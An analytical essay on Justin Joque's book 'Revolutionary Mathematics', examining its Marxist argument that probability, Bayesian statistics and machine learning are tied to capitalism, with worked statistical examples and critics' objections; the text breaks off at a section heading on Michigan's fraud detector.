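# Justin Joque's "Revolutionary Mathematics": its argument about statistics, machine learning and capitalism

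## The book, its thesis and the Marxist ideas it rests on

Justin Joque's *Revolutionary Mathematics* is about the statistics behind machine learning and how they relate to capitalism. Verso, a left-wing press, published it in 2022 with the subtitle *Artificial Intelligence, Statistics, and the Logic of Capitalism*. Machine learning is the branch of computing in which programs derive their rules from data instead of getting them from a programmer. Many of its methods come from statistical inference, which means drawing conclusions from incomplete data. Joque is the visualization librarian at the University of Michigan and writes on philosophy, technology and media. An earlier book, *Deconstruction Machines*, used the work of the French philosopher Jacques Derrida to discuss cyberwar. *Revolutionary Mathematics* interprets probability using the ideas of Karl Marx, who argued in *Capital* (1867)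 that people in a market society come to treat arrangements among themselves as facts about goods.

In a video interview also titled *Revolutionary Mathematics*, Talia Baroncelli asked Joque what had prompted the book. He pointed to the literature on algorithmic bias, above all Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression* and the work of Virginia Eubanks, which showed computer systems repeating older forms of discrimination. He admired this work but thought it left out how the systems come to have power over people at all, and what kind of economy they operate in. Unequal access to jobs, housing and credit is much older than the software. Speaking to Lydia Nobbs, a doctoral student in politics, he gave another reason, which was that many of the algorithms he read about did not work. A Michigan system for detecting benefit fraud wrongly accused tens of thousands of people. To a claimant who could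 no longer buy food, it made no difference whether the program was right, because the state acted on its output either way.

In *Infidel Mathematics*, Joque and Cheney-Lippold (2018) outlined an early version of the argument for a book that Joque then meant to write with John Cheney-Lippold, a scholar of digital culture. They compared the spread of statistical inference to Taylorism, the scientific management that reorganised factory work, and argued that a change in how statisticians understand probability was also a change in how capitalism produces things. They wrote that to seize the means of production "requires seizing the metaphysical means of objectification". The published book, which James Muldoon (2022) quotes in *Is There an Alternative to Algorithmic Capitalism?*, is less blunt and calls the task "both a political and metaphysical" one. This is easier to defend because it leaves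 room for the ordinary socialist concern with ownership.

### The thesis in steps

Readers have had trouble finding the thesis. The sociologist David Beer, in *On Revolutionary Mathematics*, compared the book's movement between mathematical detail and economic theory to the telescoping staircase in Hitchcock's *Vertigo*. Abby Cartus, a working statistician, wrote in Closed Form's *Lies, damn lies, statistics, and Verso books* (2024) that three chapters had not made clear what Joque was claiming about statistics and capitalism. Taken together, though, his interviews and the passages that reviewers quote do yield an argument with a definite order:

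1. **Probability, like price, is not a physical property.** No chemist can find the price of a good by analysing it. A forecaster may put the chance of rain at 70 percent, but tomorrow it will either rain or stay dry. Joque calls price and probability "metaphysical", by which he means real in their effects without being material. He makes an exception for quantum mechanics.
2. **Both let objects decide for people.** A price tag or a risk score confronts people as a fact to which they must respond, although other people's choices and dealings produced it.
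3. **Modern statistics judges knowledge by what it is worth.** Joque's witness is Leonard Savage, a leading figure in the Bayesian school, which treats a probability as a degree of belief. On Joque's account, Savage saw that statisticians had taken truth for their goal when the real question was which opinions are worth something.
4. **Machine learning spreads this judgement through society.** Companies and governments use it to trade shares, grant credit, choose advertisements and adjust prison sentences, and they present the results as objective. Under capitalism the usual test of a good result is whether it pays.
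5. **Repairing biased algorithms one by one therefore leaves the cause in place.** The bias comes from the economy in which the algorithms operate and from the standard of value that their owners set.

The argument depends heavily on its third step, because the first two establish only a likeness between probability and price. People also treat marriages, borders and the rules of chess as facts, though these are not physical properties, and that does not make chess capitalist. To show a connection, Joque needs evidence from inside statistics. He looks for it in the history of the discipline and in the Dutch book, a proof that derives the rules of probability from a gambler's wish to avoid certain loss. If that evidence fails, he has only an analogy between two kinds of number, and the fourth step is reduced to the observation that firms use statistics to seek profit. That would still be true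 and still matter, but it would not need a theory of probability.

The first step is also less secure than it sounds. Some philosophers, including Karl Popper, have held that a probability can be a physical disposition, so that a loaded die really has a tendency to land on six. Joque uses the example of a coin to counter this view, arguing that anyone who could measure the forces and air currents could work out how it would fall, so the 50 percent reflects a gap in the observer's knowledge. That is a reasonable position for coins and weather, but philosophers still dispute it.

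Joque is more careful about the fifth step than his summary of it suggests. He told Nobbs that research on biased systems is "incredibly important" and that he wanted to add to it. Asked how a theory of value could help people cut off from unemployment insurance, he declined to rank the two struggles and called them "mutually constitutive". *Revolutionary Mathematics and Democratic Dreams* (Rahel Süß, 2022) paraphrases his point usefully: critics of bias look for the algorithm that produced an unfair result, while Joque asks which abstractions made such a result possible. Suppose a lender corrects a scoring model that underrated Black applicants. Those applicants benefit, but the lender still ranks everyone by expected profit, and people whom earlier discrimination left poor still tend to rank low. The fifth step concerns this remaining disadvantage, but it gives no reason to leave the model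 uncorrected.

### What Joque does not claim

Joque called statistical models powerful tools that do describe real conditions; his complaint is that those conditions are unjust. Cartus suspected that the book was going to equate Bayesian methods with capitalism and both with evil, and added that this would be "really stupid". Joque rejects that position. He told Baroncelli that he does not regard Bayesian statistics as bad bourgeois statistics in need of a replacement, and he credits the Bayesians with the important discovery that the production of knowledge is always bound up with political economy. The 2018 outline had already disclaimed any wish to argue against statistics, and a footnote in it conceded that machine learning is often not wholly Bayesian.

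Joque does not think people could do without abstraction. He told Baroncelli that nobody deals with bare matter, because even the soil underfoot counts as land or as something that might yield a crop. Any society, capitalist or not, needs shared measures to organise work and move goods around. This rules out a romantic reading of his argument, in which people would throw off the machines and meet one another directly. It also means he cannot object to credit scores or prices merely for being abstract. He has to say what is wrong with these particular abstractions, and his answer each time is that they serve exchange and profit.

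Joque takes a middle position on technology. He argues that tools do not determine their own outcomes and that people can use them for different ends, but that they "smuggle with them certain metaphysical understandings of the world". An environmental group that uses machine learning to model the climate is doing something useful, but with methods that others shaped for the market.

### The order of the book

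Verso Books' *Revolutionary mathematics* (2022) has 232 pages and, by Cartus's count, eight chapters. Joque begins with algorithms and with objectification, an idea he takes from Marx. He introduces machine learning before the statistics that explain it. In the excerpt Verso chose, *Technology has been turned against humanity's very survival*, Joque (2022) calls machine learning "metaphysically tied" to capitalism and promises to show how. He then traces the history of statistics from Ronald Fisher's methods for experiments, through the more commercial approach of Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, to the modern revival of Thomas Bayes. On page 115, in a sentence Cartus quotes, he matches the three to agrarian, industrial and information-age society in turn. He then turns to what he calls informational capitalism, an economy in which profit depends on collecting data and turning it into decisions.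 He ends by calling for "new mysteries", abstractions other than those of the market.

Muldoon divides the programme into a critical phase and an experimental one, and finds the critical phase much more fully developed. Most of the book is diagnosis, which supports his view, and that diagnosis relies on the concept of objectification throughout.

### Objectification

Joque uses "objectification" to mean that things take over work people would otherwise have to do among themselves, such as keeping accounts, remembering obligations and reaching decisions. This is close to the reverse of the everyday sense, in which people are treated as things. Sonia Balagopalan (2022), in *Can We Radicalize Math Education?*, quotes his definition that objectification occurs when "decisions of social actors cease to appear as decisions" and begin to look natural and beyond challenge. Joque often says, figuratively,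 that objects think for us. A price tag, for example, spares buyer and seller a negotiation, and after a while neither notices that there was anything to negotiate.

Joque explained the idea to Baroncelli using the example of a cup of coffee priced at three dollars. A customer who thinks it is worth only a dollar fifty must still pay the full price or go without. That price results from the wages, rents and bargains of growers, shippers, landlords and baristas, though it seems to be a property of the coffee, like its temperature. The market condenses all those dealings into one number, and customers don't need to know anything about them. For this reason Joque describes capitalism as the original machine learning, a vast network that takes in scattered information about labour and goods and produces figures that people act on.

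The second example involves an actual computer. Taylor Hines, who teaches at Arizona State University, quotes it at length in Damage's *Meet the New Math, Same as the Old Math*. An airline cancels a flight, and a passenger asks the representative at the desk for a seat on another. The representative looks at the screen, sympathises, and explains that the computer will not allow it. However good the passenger's case, arguing at the desk cannot change the booking, because someone at the airline decided that desk staff should not have that power. At the desk, this no longer looks like a decision, and the passenger has nobody to argue with.

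Credit scores, unlike the airline example, purport to measure something, namely how likely a person is to repay a loan. Joque thinks their accuracy is less important than their effects. In a passage that Hines quotes, he says credit reports matter because of their capacity "to produce a world that corresponds to their priorities by limiting access to capital". Lenders consult the score, so a low one makes loans expensive or unobtainable, and people who want a mortgage start to arrange their lives around raising it, even if they think the system is absurd. As Joque told Baroncelli, they can refuse to take part only if they can also do without the mortgage and the car loan.

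Joque, again as quoted by Hines, says objectification has two functions: an object remembers for people, and in doing so it also believes for them. The shopper does not have to believe in any theory of value for the price to hold, just as the borrower does not have to trust the score. Neither function is bad in itself. Joque calls objectification a productive kind of forgetting and grants that it can free people from drudgery. Muldoon notes that Joque traces it from the tally stick, a notched piece of wood that recorded debts, to the blockchain. With tally sticks, villagers did not have to remember every debt.

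The three examples are less alike than Joque's use of them implies. Nobody sets the general level of coffee prices; it emerges from millions of transactions, and a shop that ignored it would lose either its customers or its margin. An airline, by contrast, can change its booking rules at any time. Credit scores fall in between, because identifiable companies write the formulas and legislators can regulate them, but competition pushes lenders to sort borrowers by risk. These differences matter for the fifth step of the thesis, because piecemeal repair is more likely to work than Joque's theory of markets suggests when a system has an identifiable author. His theory fits best where any firm that dropped the practice would lose business to a firm that kept it.

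### Lukács and the limits of exposure

Marxists usually discuss this subject under the name reification and cite Georg Lukács, the Hungarian philosopher who published *History and Class Consciousness* in 1923. For Lukács, reification occurs when a relation between people takes on the character of a thing. Joque considers him half right. Lukács studied the result, a disguised social relation, and what the disguise conceals, while Joque studies the process by which objects come to manage people's affairs. He argues that the important fact concealed is that objects now make the decisions.

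The distinction is small, but it changes what a critic should do. If the problem is a disguise, the remedy is dereification, which means exposing the social relations behind an apparently objective thing. Joque told Nobbs that much of the left still takes this as the goal. But exposure accomplishes little if the problem is that the object performs a function. The passenger who understands that managers programmed the booking system is still stuck at the airport. Joque thinks dereification is useful only for helping people build fairer abstractions.

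Joque supports the point with an example from mathematics. In 1734 the philosopher George Berkeley addressed a pamphlet to an "infidel mathematician", the phrase behind the title of the 2018 outline. Berkeley complained that the new calculus relied on quantities that its users treated as nonzero in one line of a proof and as zero in the next. He was right, but calculus still worked. The example shows that people can expose a technique's weak foundations without disabling it. It is weaker support for the conclusion that such foundations must stay mysterious, because nineteenth-century mathematicians gave calculus a rigorous basis.

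Joque and Lukács disagree less than it first appears. In a 1967 preface, Lukács criticised his own early book for equating objectification with alienation, as if every human product that takes on an independent existence were a loss to its makers. Joque comes close to this correction when he insists that some objectification is harmless and that all societies need it.

### Real abstraction and abstract domination

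Exposing prices as a human creation does not undo them, because people make them by acting. Alfred Sohn-Rethel (1899–1990), a German Marxist, built a theory of knowledge on this observation. When two traders exchange cloth for grain, they treat the goods as equal in value and set aside their differences. This abstraction takes place in the exchange itself, whatever the traders think, so Marxists call it a real abstraction. Sohn-Rethel claimed that abstract thought, including mathematics and philosophy, first arose in societies that had coined money and grew out of this habit of equating unlike things.

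Joque applies the idea of real abstraction to probability. A credit score equates different people, much as exchange equates cloth and grain. A nurse in Detroit and a farmer in Ohio can both score 640. Their lender acts on the number, so treating them as equivalent has effects whether or not anyone believes they are alike. The 2018 outline states the general principle that statistics rests on "an objectified set of beliefs about what is equivalent and hence computable". Joque's argument does not need Sohn-Rethel's much more speculative account of where mathematics came from, and is easier to defend without it.

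The outline also draws on Sohn-Rethel's hope that humanity would pass from uncontrolled to fully conscious development. Joque and Cheney-Lippold thought computers had made this technically possible just as it became politically unachievable. Their example was the austerity of the 2010s, when, as they saw it, markets run largely by trading algorithms pressed governments to cut spending and governments felt unable to refuse. The example seems to overstate the algorithms' role, since bond markets constrained governments well before computers did the trading, and politicians who favoured cuts had their own reasons.

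Joque takes the idea that no person is in charge of capitalism from Moishe Postone, the historian who wrote *Time, Labor, and Social Domination* (1993). In Postone's account, workers must sell their labour to pay the rent, capitalists must make a profit or go under, and both are compelled by a system that their own activity keeps going. Postone called this abstract domination and described capital itself as the subject of capitalist society. Joque finds this persuasive, which explains why he shows little interest in villains and why he doubts the idea of a revolutionary subject, the class or group that Marxists have traditionally expected to overturn the system. He told Baroncelli that he would rather look for ways to change the objective conditions under which everyone acts.

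The other half of the pair, concrete domination, is Joque's term for particular acts of violence, often along lines of race and gender. He argues that markets take up these acts and make them profitable. He told Nobbs, for example, that YouTube's engineers did not set out to promote white supremacists but built a system to maximise profit. In his account, the system detected that extreme videos keep people watching, and the system and the videos now reinforce each other. Joque offers no measurements, so the example illustrates a mechanism but doesn't show how often YouTube's recommendations work this way. In the excerpt from the book, he writes more generally that machine learning shifts domination towards the abstract realm of capital and probability, yet still carries history forward, because a system built only to predict will reproduce the patterns in its data.

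### Why Marx and not Latour

A theory in which objects make decisions can be compared with the work of Bruno Latour, the French sociologist of science who argued that things as well as people act in social life. Nobbs suggested to Joque that if nobody at YouTube intended the outcome, the object may have a power of its own. Joque answered that Latour "only gets it half-right". In Joque's reading, Latour starts with solid objects and traces the relations between them, whereas Marx starts with relations between people and shows how they take the form of an object. On this view, an algorithm that disadvantages Black borrowers maintains relations of domination that people built into it, and has no mysterious agency of its own.

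This is hard on Latour, who made much the same observation. In his 1991 essay *Technology Is Society Made Durable*, he described a hotel manager who grows tired of asking guests to leave their keys at the desk and attaches a heavy weight to each one. The guests then hand in the keys to be rid of the weight. The manager has turned his request into a piece of metal, which is nearly what Joque means by objectification. The two disagree instead about what an investigator may assume in advance. Latour wanted researchers to follow each network wherever it led, without deciding beforehand that capital or class lay behind it. Joque does decide beforehand, which lets him explain why the airline desk, the credit bureau and the video site resemble one another. But he then has to show, for statistics as much as for software, that capitalism is what they have in common.

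## The evidence from the history and mathematics of statistics

Joque looks for that common source in a long dispute over what a statistical test is for. According to Süß, Joque concludes that knowledge is subordinated to exchange value. Ten heads in ten coin flips illustrate how the methods differ.

### Three readings of ten heads

Ronald Fisher (1890–1962), the English statistician whose methods are still taught in introductory courses, taught researchers to suppose that only chance is at work, then calculate how often chance would give a result at least as extreme as theirs. A fair coin gives ten heads in ten flips with probability (1/2)^10, which is 1/1024, or about 0.1 percent. Fisher usually used a threshold of one in twenty, which he called arbitrary but convenient, so ten heads is strong evidence against the coin being fair, but not proof. Joque stressed to Nobbs that Fisher accepted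 this, and expected scientists to keep gathering evidence against chance without ever reaching certainty. The 0.1 percent is also not the probability that the coin is fair, since the calculation assumes that it is. Cartus writes in Closed Form that she spends her working days arguing with surgeons who misread such figures.

Jerzy Neyman, a Polish mathematician, and Egon Pearson of University College London changed the question that statistical tests were meant to answer. In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), they doubted that a test based on probability could give valuable evidence about the truth of any particular hypothesis. They looked instead for "rules to govern our behaviour" that would keep people from being wrong too often in the long run. Suppose a gaming house throws out every coin that shows ten heads in ten flips. On average, it will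 wrongly discard one fair coin in 1,024. It will also keep 65 percent of crooked coins that have a 90 percent chance of landing heads. If the house also discards coins that show nine heads, it will keep only 26 percent of those crooked coins, but it will throw out 11 fair coins in every 1,024.

Joque attaches most weight to the next step, which is putting a price on the errors. His example is a steel mill that is 99 percent sure its steel meets the promised quality and records the remaining 1 percent in its accounts as a loss. If discarding a fair coin costs the gaming house $1,000, the strict rule costs it about $0.98 for each fair coin tested, and the looser rule about $10.74. The manager can then ask whether catching more crooked coins is worth the extra $9.77, without needing an opinion about the particular coin being tested.

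Leonard Savage, an American, and Bruno de Finetti, an Italian who had worked as an actuary, let people express their opinions as probabilities. A strict frequentist, who defines probability as a long-run frequency, cannot say how probable it is that a particular coin has two heads, because it either does or doesn't, but a Bayesian can. Suppose a Bayesian begins 1 percent sure that the coin is two-headed and 99 percent sure that it is fair, so the odds are 1 to 99. The coin then lands heads ten times in a row. A two-headed coin always does this and a fair one does it once in 1,024 tries, so Bayes' theorem multiplies the odds by 1,024. They become 1,024 to 99, or about 91 percent for two-headed. Someone who began at one in a million would reach only 0.1 percent after the same ten tosses.

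Savage tied these beliefs to choices. Joque's earlier essay *Chances Are*, in the magazine Real Life, quotes Savage's remark that statisticians had usually thought of their problems as "deciding what to say rather than what to do". Suppose the person who is now 91 percent sure has to decide whether to accuse the coin's owner. A false accusation would cost $1,000, and staying silent about a real fraud would cost $50. Accusing then has an expected cost of about $88 and silence about $46, so it is better to stay silent even though the accusation is very probably true. This is what Joque means when he writes that many Bayesians ask whether it is profitable to act as if a claim were true.

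But the calculation doesn't require dollars. Savage measured outcomes in utility, a number that represents how strongly a person prefers one outcome to another, and a doctor could use the same calculation to weigh a missed cancer against a needless operation. Joque has shown that this kind of statistics needs some standard of value, but his essay moves quickly from there to return on investment, which is the standard a company would choose. The profit motive comes from the company's choice, since the theorem would work as well with another standard.

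De Finetti is closer to Joque on what probability is. In the preface to his 1974 treatise he wrote "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST", which Bayesian Spectacles uses as the title of *Probability Does Not Exist (Part III)*. He meant that probability exists only as somebody's degree of belief. This view is very nearly the first step of Joque's thesis, and de Finetti reached it without drawing on Marx.

### Factories, farms and armies

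Statisticians themselves fought over the link between statistics and commerce before Joque wrote about it. In a 1955 summary reprinted in Error Statistics' *R.A. Fisher* (2017), Fisher attacked the attempt to turn scientific tests into "some kind of acceptance procedure", a factory's routine for passing or rejecting a batch of goods. Birnbaum (1977) gives the standard example for the Neyman-Pearson theory, a lamp manufacturer who tests a sample of lamps before deciding whether to market the batch, and traces it to a paper Neyman and Pearson published in 1936. Pearson had by then written a book for the British Standards Institution, *The application of statistical methods to industrial standardisation and quality control* (1935). Joque therefore has good grounds for calling Neyman and Pearson's statistics industrial.

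The 1933 paper fits his account less well, because it puts no prices on errors. Using the example of a court, Neyman and Pearson ask whether it is worse to convict an innocent person or acquit a guilty one. They reply that this depends on the punishment, the danger to the community and current ethical views. They leave the balance between the two errors "to the investigator". The mathematician Abraham Wald made the losses from errors a formal part of the theory a few years later. Joque's steel mill example is closer to Wald's work than to the 1933 paper, which supposedly began the change.

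Pearson also denied the commercial origin outright. Fisher had connected the new approach with Soviet five-year plans, and Pearson replied that there had been no "sudden descent upon British soil of Russian ideas". The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo quotes this reply in *Ideas came into my head as I sat on a gate* (2013). Pearson said that some of his early ideas had come to him on a gate overlooking an experimental blackcurrant plot, which Mayo (2016), in *History of statistics sleuths out there*, places at the East Malling Research Station. Mayo considers Pearson less attached than Neyman to the idea that tests merely govern behaviour, and Error Statistics' *Statistical Concepts in Their Relation to Reality* (2019) warns against treating him as a champion of that idea.

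Pearson's memory of a fruit farm doesn't establish how industry later used his methods, but Fisher's jibe about five-year plans is a harder problem for Joque. A Soviet steel mill also had to decide which batches to ship, and lost something when it scrapped good steel. If planners and capitalists need the same calculation, it may come from mass production under any kind of ownership. Joque would have to show that weighing the losses from errors in this way is unique to production for profit, and the steel-mill example does not show this.

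Cartus objects most angrily to the word "agrarian", Joque's label for the society that Fisher's statistics suited. Fisher joined the Rothamsted agricultural station in 1919. John Bennet Lawes, an industrialist who had patented an artificial fertiliser, founded it in 1843, and its experiments compared the effects of chemical fertilisers on crop yields. Fisher also corresponded with William Gosset, a brewer at Guinness who developed methods for small samples. Cartus argues that this was industrial agriculture and that Joque has confused a method with the place where someone used it. Neyman, on the other side of Joque's contrast, also had an agricultural background, which blurs the labels. According to Amstat News, he learned most of his statistics through his own work, especially on agricultural experiments, and the 1933 paper lists him as a lecturer at an agricultural college in Warsaw.

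Cartus had read three of the book's eight chapters and looked ahead for the "agrarian" sentence, so her view of the whole argument should carry less weight than her facts about Rothamsted. Those facts weaken Joque's argument less than she supposes. If Fisher too was serving manufacturers, statistics was tied to capitalism earlier than Joque's sequence implies. That undermines his story of a turn from truth to value, but not his claim that statistics and capitalism are connected. Joque could reply, as he told Nobbs, that Savage's generation had openly admitted what had always been the case. But the revolution would then consist mainly of that admission.

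She also disputes the order of events. Before Fisher, she points out, most work on probability concerned reasoning from observed effects back to their likely causes, then called inverse probability. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace solved that problem independently of Bayes, and she sees the modern turn to Bayes as a return to this older tradition. That return is also far from complete, because frequentist methods remain the norm in many fields, including the clinical research she works on, though machine learning may be an exception.

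Some of Joque's dates are unreliable. He told Baroncelli that Thomas Bayes invented Bayesian statistics in the nineteenth century, but Bayes, a Presbyterian minister, died in 1761 and his essay appeared in 1763. *Chances Are* gives the right century, so this was probably a slip of the tongue. In the same interview, Joque said that Bayes took the regularity of probability as proof of God, and he treats the market as the modern replacement for that divine guarantee. In the 1763 publication, the religious argument appears in the introduction by Richard Price, the friend who sent the essay to the Royal Society. *Essay on Bayes*, a modern commentary, adds that Bayes did not refer to "subjectivity" either. Twentieth-century writers built a school on personal belief and attached his name to it.

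That timing suits Joque, who is writing about the modern school. *Making Statistics Work* (2026), from the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, places Savage in a 1950s circle that combined probability with game theory, military and industrial planning, and economics. The circle included the free-market economist Milton Friedman, with whom Savage wrote a well-known paper on choice under risk. This is better evidence for Joque than the matching of three methods to three kinds of society, because it documents direct contact between economists and Bayesians. But governments were early users too, not only businesses. McGrayne's *The Theory That Never Died* (2014) describes how Britain and the United States secretly used Bayes's rule during the Second World War and the Cold War, when most statisticians were still arguing about whether it was respectable.

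### The market inside the proof

Joque's argument from the Dutch book does not depend on who paid the statisticians. He starts from the difficulty of showing that a personal probability is wrong. If a forecaster puts the chance of rain at 60 percent, a dry day does not refute the forecast, which allowed a 40 percent chance of no rain. If no single event can refute a personal probability, something else has to stop people from choosing whatever numbers they like.

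De Finetti's solution was to treat a probability as a price. EPFL's *Dutch book* describes a person who must name a price for a promise to pay $1 if a certain candidate wins an election. An opponent then decides whether to buy or sell the promise at that price. In Joque's example, someone believes there is a 60 percent chance of rain and a 70 percent chance of no rain, and so will pay $0.60 for a ticket that returns $1 if it rains and $0.70 for one that returns $1 if it doesn't. The two tickets cost $1.30 and exactly one of them will return $1, so the buyer loses $0.30 whether or not it rains. If the second belief is lowered to 30 percent, the person still loses, because the opponent buys both tickets for $0.90 and collects $1. Only prices that add up to exactly $1 avoid a certain loss, which is the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to one. Similar bets produce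 the other rules of probability.

Joque concludes that probability and statistics are "founded on this idea of the market and on the exchange of contracts". Beer complained that the connections between the book's mathematics and its account of capitalism are very thin, and called the result "suggestive rather than conclusive". In this case the connection is close. De Finetti's probability is a price, and financial mathematicians value options with a theorem closely related to his work. It says that prices allowing no riskless profit behave like probabilities. Joque could also cite earlier examples. Bayes defined probability in 1763 by the value of an expectation, and in 1654 Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat worked out how two players should divide the stakes of an unfinished game.

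The early dates create a problem because exchange is much older than capitalism. In Marx's account, a weaver who sells linen to buy a Bible is exchanging goods, while capital appears when someone buys in order to sell for more, and the gain comes from the labour of hired workers. Two people who bet on rain hire no workers. De Finetti's bettor does not seek a profit either, since someone who will buy or sell at the same price expects to gain nothing either way. Professional bookmakers do seek a profit. They set odds whose implied probabilities add up to more than 100 percent and make their money from the difference.

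The bets can also be read as standing for actions in general. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher who gave an early version of the argument in 1926, observed that people who go to the station are betting that a train will run, though nobody sold them that bet. On this reading, a Dutch book is a combination of choices that is bound to defeat itself, and a commune planning its harvest would have as much reason to avoid one as a hedge fund would.

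Other derivations involve no bets. The simplest uses counting. Out of 100 days, the wet and dry ones add up to 100, so their frequencies add up to one. Joque would reply that someone has to choose which days to count, which statisticians call choosing the reference class, and that frequentism is therefore less objective than it looks. He also cites two Bayesians, Dennis Lindley and Lawrence Phillips, who showed that a researcher's intentions can change a frequentist result. In their example, a coin shows nine heads and three tails. If the researcher had planned twelve flips, a fair coin would give nine or more heads 7.3 percent of the time. If the researcher had planned to stop at the third tail, the figure would be 3.3 percent. By Fisher's usual threshold, the result is significant only under the second plan. The example does show that an apparently objective number can depend on human decisions,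 but those decisions are the experimenter's, and markets play no part in them.

The physicist Richard Cox published another argument in 1946. He assumed that degrees of plausibility are numbers, that the plausibility of a statement determines the plausibility of its denial, and that the plausibility of two statements both being true depends on the plausibility of the first and the plausibility of the second given the first. Under some technical conditions, which mathematicians still argue about, such numbers must obey the rules of probability, apart from a possible change of scale.

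More recent philosophers, notably James Joyce in 1998, have argued from accuracy, scoring a belief by its distance from the truth, often by squaring the gap. The person with beliefs of 60 and 70 percent gets a total penalty of 0.65 if it rains and 0.45 if it stays dry. With beliefs of 45 and 55 percent, the penalties would be about 0.61 and 0.41. The second pair, which adds up to 100 percent, is closer to the truth whether or not it rains. Joque might answer that a penalty is a kind of valuation too. That seems right, but this penalty measures closeness to the truth, which he thinks statisticians gave up as an aim. De Finetti later used squared penalties alongside bets.

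The market is therefore one of several ways to approach probability, and the claim that all of probability rests on it is too strong. Joque told Baroncelli that people "keep coming back to" the Dutch book argument, and he may have a point. A historian of capitalism could fairly ask why so many writers find a bet more convincing than a count, but the answer would explain their preference without changing the mathematics.

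### Labour instead of exchange

Some Marxists think this is the wrong place to look. Matteo Pasquinelli, a philosopher of science in Venice, argues that artificial intelligence grew out of the organisation and measurement of labour. His 2024 essay *Beyond the Schism of Value Form and Labor Form in AI Studies* contrasts this view with theories that start from the value form, Marx's term for the shape value takes in exchange, as a commodity or as money. Pasquinelli thinks a machine's design emerges gradually from how people already work together, including their movements, tools and relations with one another. He therefore credits workers with knowledge that histories of technology often neglect. He also borrows from Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century designer of calculating engines, the principle that an employer can tell from the division of labour exactly how much of each grade of skill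 to buy. A machine that reproduces this division therefore has a measure of labour and a ranking of workers built into it.

Pasquinelli objects in particular to arguments that find the same form in two places and conclude that one produced the other. His targets include Sohn-Rethel's theory of coined money and abstract thought, and Seb Franklin's more recent attempt to explain digital technology by the form of value. He finds the same fault in a labour theorist, the historian Franz Borkenau, who derived mechanical science from the division of labour in workshops. He allows that analogies can start an inquiry, but thinks they seldom amount to a thesis. The essay does not mention Joque.

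Joque does argue from resemblance in a couple of places. He matches Fisher, Neyman and Pearson, and Bayes to three kinds of society. He also compares the coin as money with the coin that teachers flip to explain probability. Cartus picks out this comparison and notes that many of the early examples used dice or tickets drawn from urns. The Dutch book is different, because the proof depends on the contracts.

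A labour account would also explain the lamp factory well, since sampling there replaced some of the work of inspecting every lamp. But Pasquinelli's essay contains no evidence about Fisher, Neyman or Savage, and he says that theories of labour and of value can hardly be separated. Joque is close to Pasquinelli in *Chances Are*, which extends the 2018 outline's comparison with Taylorism to Henry Ford's factories. Joque writes that Taylor and Ford automated the production of goods and that the Bayesian revolution is doing the same for the production of knowledge. This comparison concerns how employers organise work and doesn't depend on the Dutch book argument.

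## The evidence from software in use, and what the book claims about AI

In 2008 Chris Anderson, the editor of the technology magazine Wired, published "The End of Theory", which claimed that companies with enough data no longer needed models of why things happen. Google, for example, ranked web pages by statistics about the links leading to them, and did not have to know what made one page better than another. The media theorist Galloway remembers in *Big Bro* that he snickered at the article, but Joque takes it seriously. In Verso's excerpt from the book, Joque replies that the models are still there, and that someone has to decide how to build them and what their results mean. Someone also has to prevent overfitting, in which a program matches the accidents of its training data so closely that it fails on new cases. Google's method was also based on a theory, that people link to pages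 they find useful.

Joque also considers a better defence of correlation, from the informatics scholar Geoffrey Bowker. Biologists can match clusters of genes to diseases without sorting patients by ethnicity, which avoids a crude stereotype. But race and gender have real consequences, even though they are poor scientific categories. A lender that deletes race from its records can no longer check whether it refuses Black applicants more often. Joque quotes the media theorist Wendy Chun's remark that "there are no random initial conditions", and concludes that systems built only to predict will reproduce the history in their data.

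That conclusion is too strong. A weather forecast has no effect on the weather, and a hospital predicts infections to prevent them. A prediction reproduces the past only if someone acts on it in a way that makes it come true or hides the evidence against it. Lenders often do this. A bank that turns away everyone its model expects to default never learns which of them would have repaid, and next year's data cover only the people it accepted.

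### From Bayes to machine learning

The book's history of statistics bears on AI only if the Bayesian revival helped to produce machine learning. Joque gave Baroncelli two reasons to think it did. The first is that Bayesian methods are easier to automate, because a program can start with a guess and apply the same formula to each new observation. The second is that only a Bayesian can say there is a 2 percent chance that a particular visitor to a website will click on an advertisement.

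The first reason is partly right. Suppose a website starts with a guess equivalent to 2 clicks in 100 views, then shows the advertisement 50 times and gets 3 clicks. The new estimate is 5 in 150, or 3.3 percent, and nobody has to intervene before the next view. But a program can update the plain frequency, 3 in 50, just as easily. Cartus, in Closed Form, says frequentist methods are the automatic ones. She cites the statistician Bradley Efron, who asked in the mid-1980s why everyone wasn't a Bayesian and answered that frequentist techniques were much easier to apply. A Bayesian must first choose a prior, or starting belief, which takes some knowledge of the problem. Cartus adds that, in practice, analysts usually take their priors from published frequencies.

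For an advertiser's purposes, the second reason is wrong. A common method called logistic regression multiplies each fact about a visitor by a weight, adds the results into a score z, and converts the score into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−z). A score of −3.9 gives about 2 percent. The software chooses the weights that make the recorded clicks and non-clicks most probable, which requires no prior. If a click is worth a dollar, showing the advertisement is worth two cents, whether the 2 percent describes this visitor or, as a strict frequentist would say, only visitors of this kind.

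In a 2018 footnote, Joque and Cheney-Lippold conceded that machine learning is often not wholly Bayesian, but called Bayesianism "a spark" that set off a broader change in how people extract meaning from data. There is some evidence for this claim about influence. Schneiß (2024), in *Über die mathematischen Grundlagen des Informationskapitalismus*, repeats an anecdote from the book about Michael Lynch, a software entrepreneur who in 2000 called Bayesian statistics the "key to a secret garden". But neural networks, the basis of today's language models, have a different origin. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of the late 1950s learned by correcting its mistakes and used no priors.

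Schneiß thinks Joque exaggerates the break between the two schools. *Situated Bayes* (2025), a feminist study of Bayesian knowledge, treats machine learning as "an ensemble of techniques" that people select, modify and combine. The study concedes that this leaves less room for some critical theorists' sweeping scorn of mathematics. Cartus likewise says that almost any statistical technique can be used for machine learning, and that the techniques have optimisation for prediction in common.

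Optimisation supports Joque's argument better than Bayes does, because somebody has to choose what to optimise. One of his examples, as Schneiß reports it, is a program that Walmart used in 2004 to forecast what shoppers in Florida would buy during a hurricane. The forecast was based on what customers had bought during an earlier hurricane, and the company stocked its warehouses to match. Walmart needed only counts of past sales, not an explanation of why people wanted those goods or a theory of subjective probability. But because the program forecast sales, its data left out households that could not afford supplies during the earlier hurricane. The example supports the fourth step of Joque's thesis, in which firms judge results by whether they make money, without relying on the third, which concerns statistical theory.

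### Michigan's fraud detector

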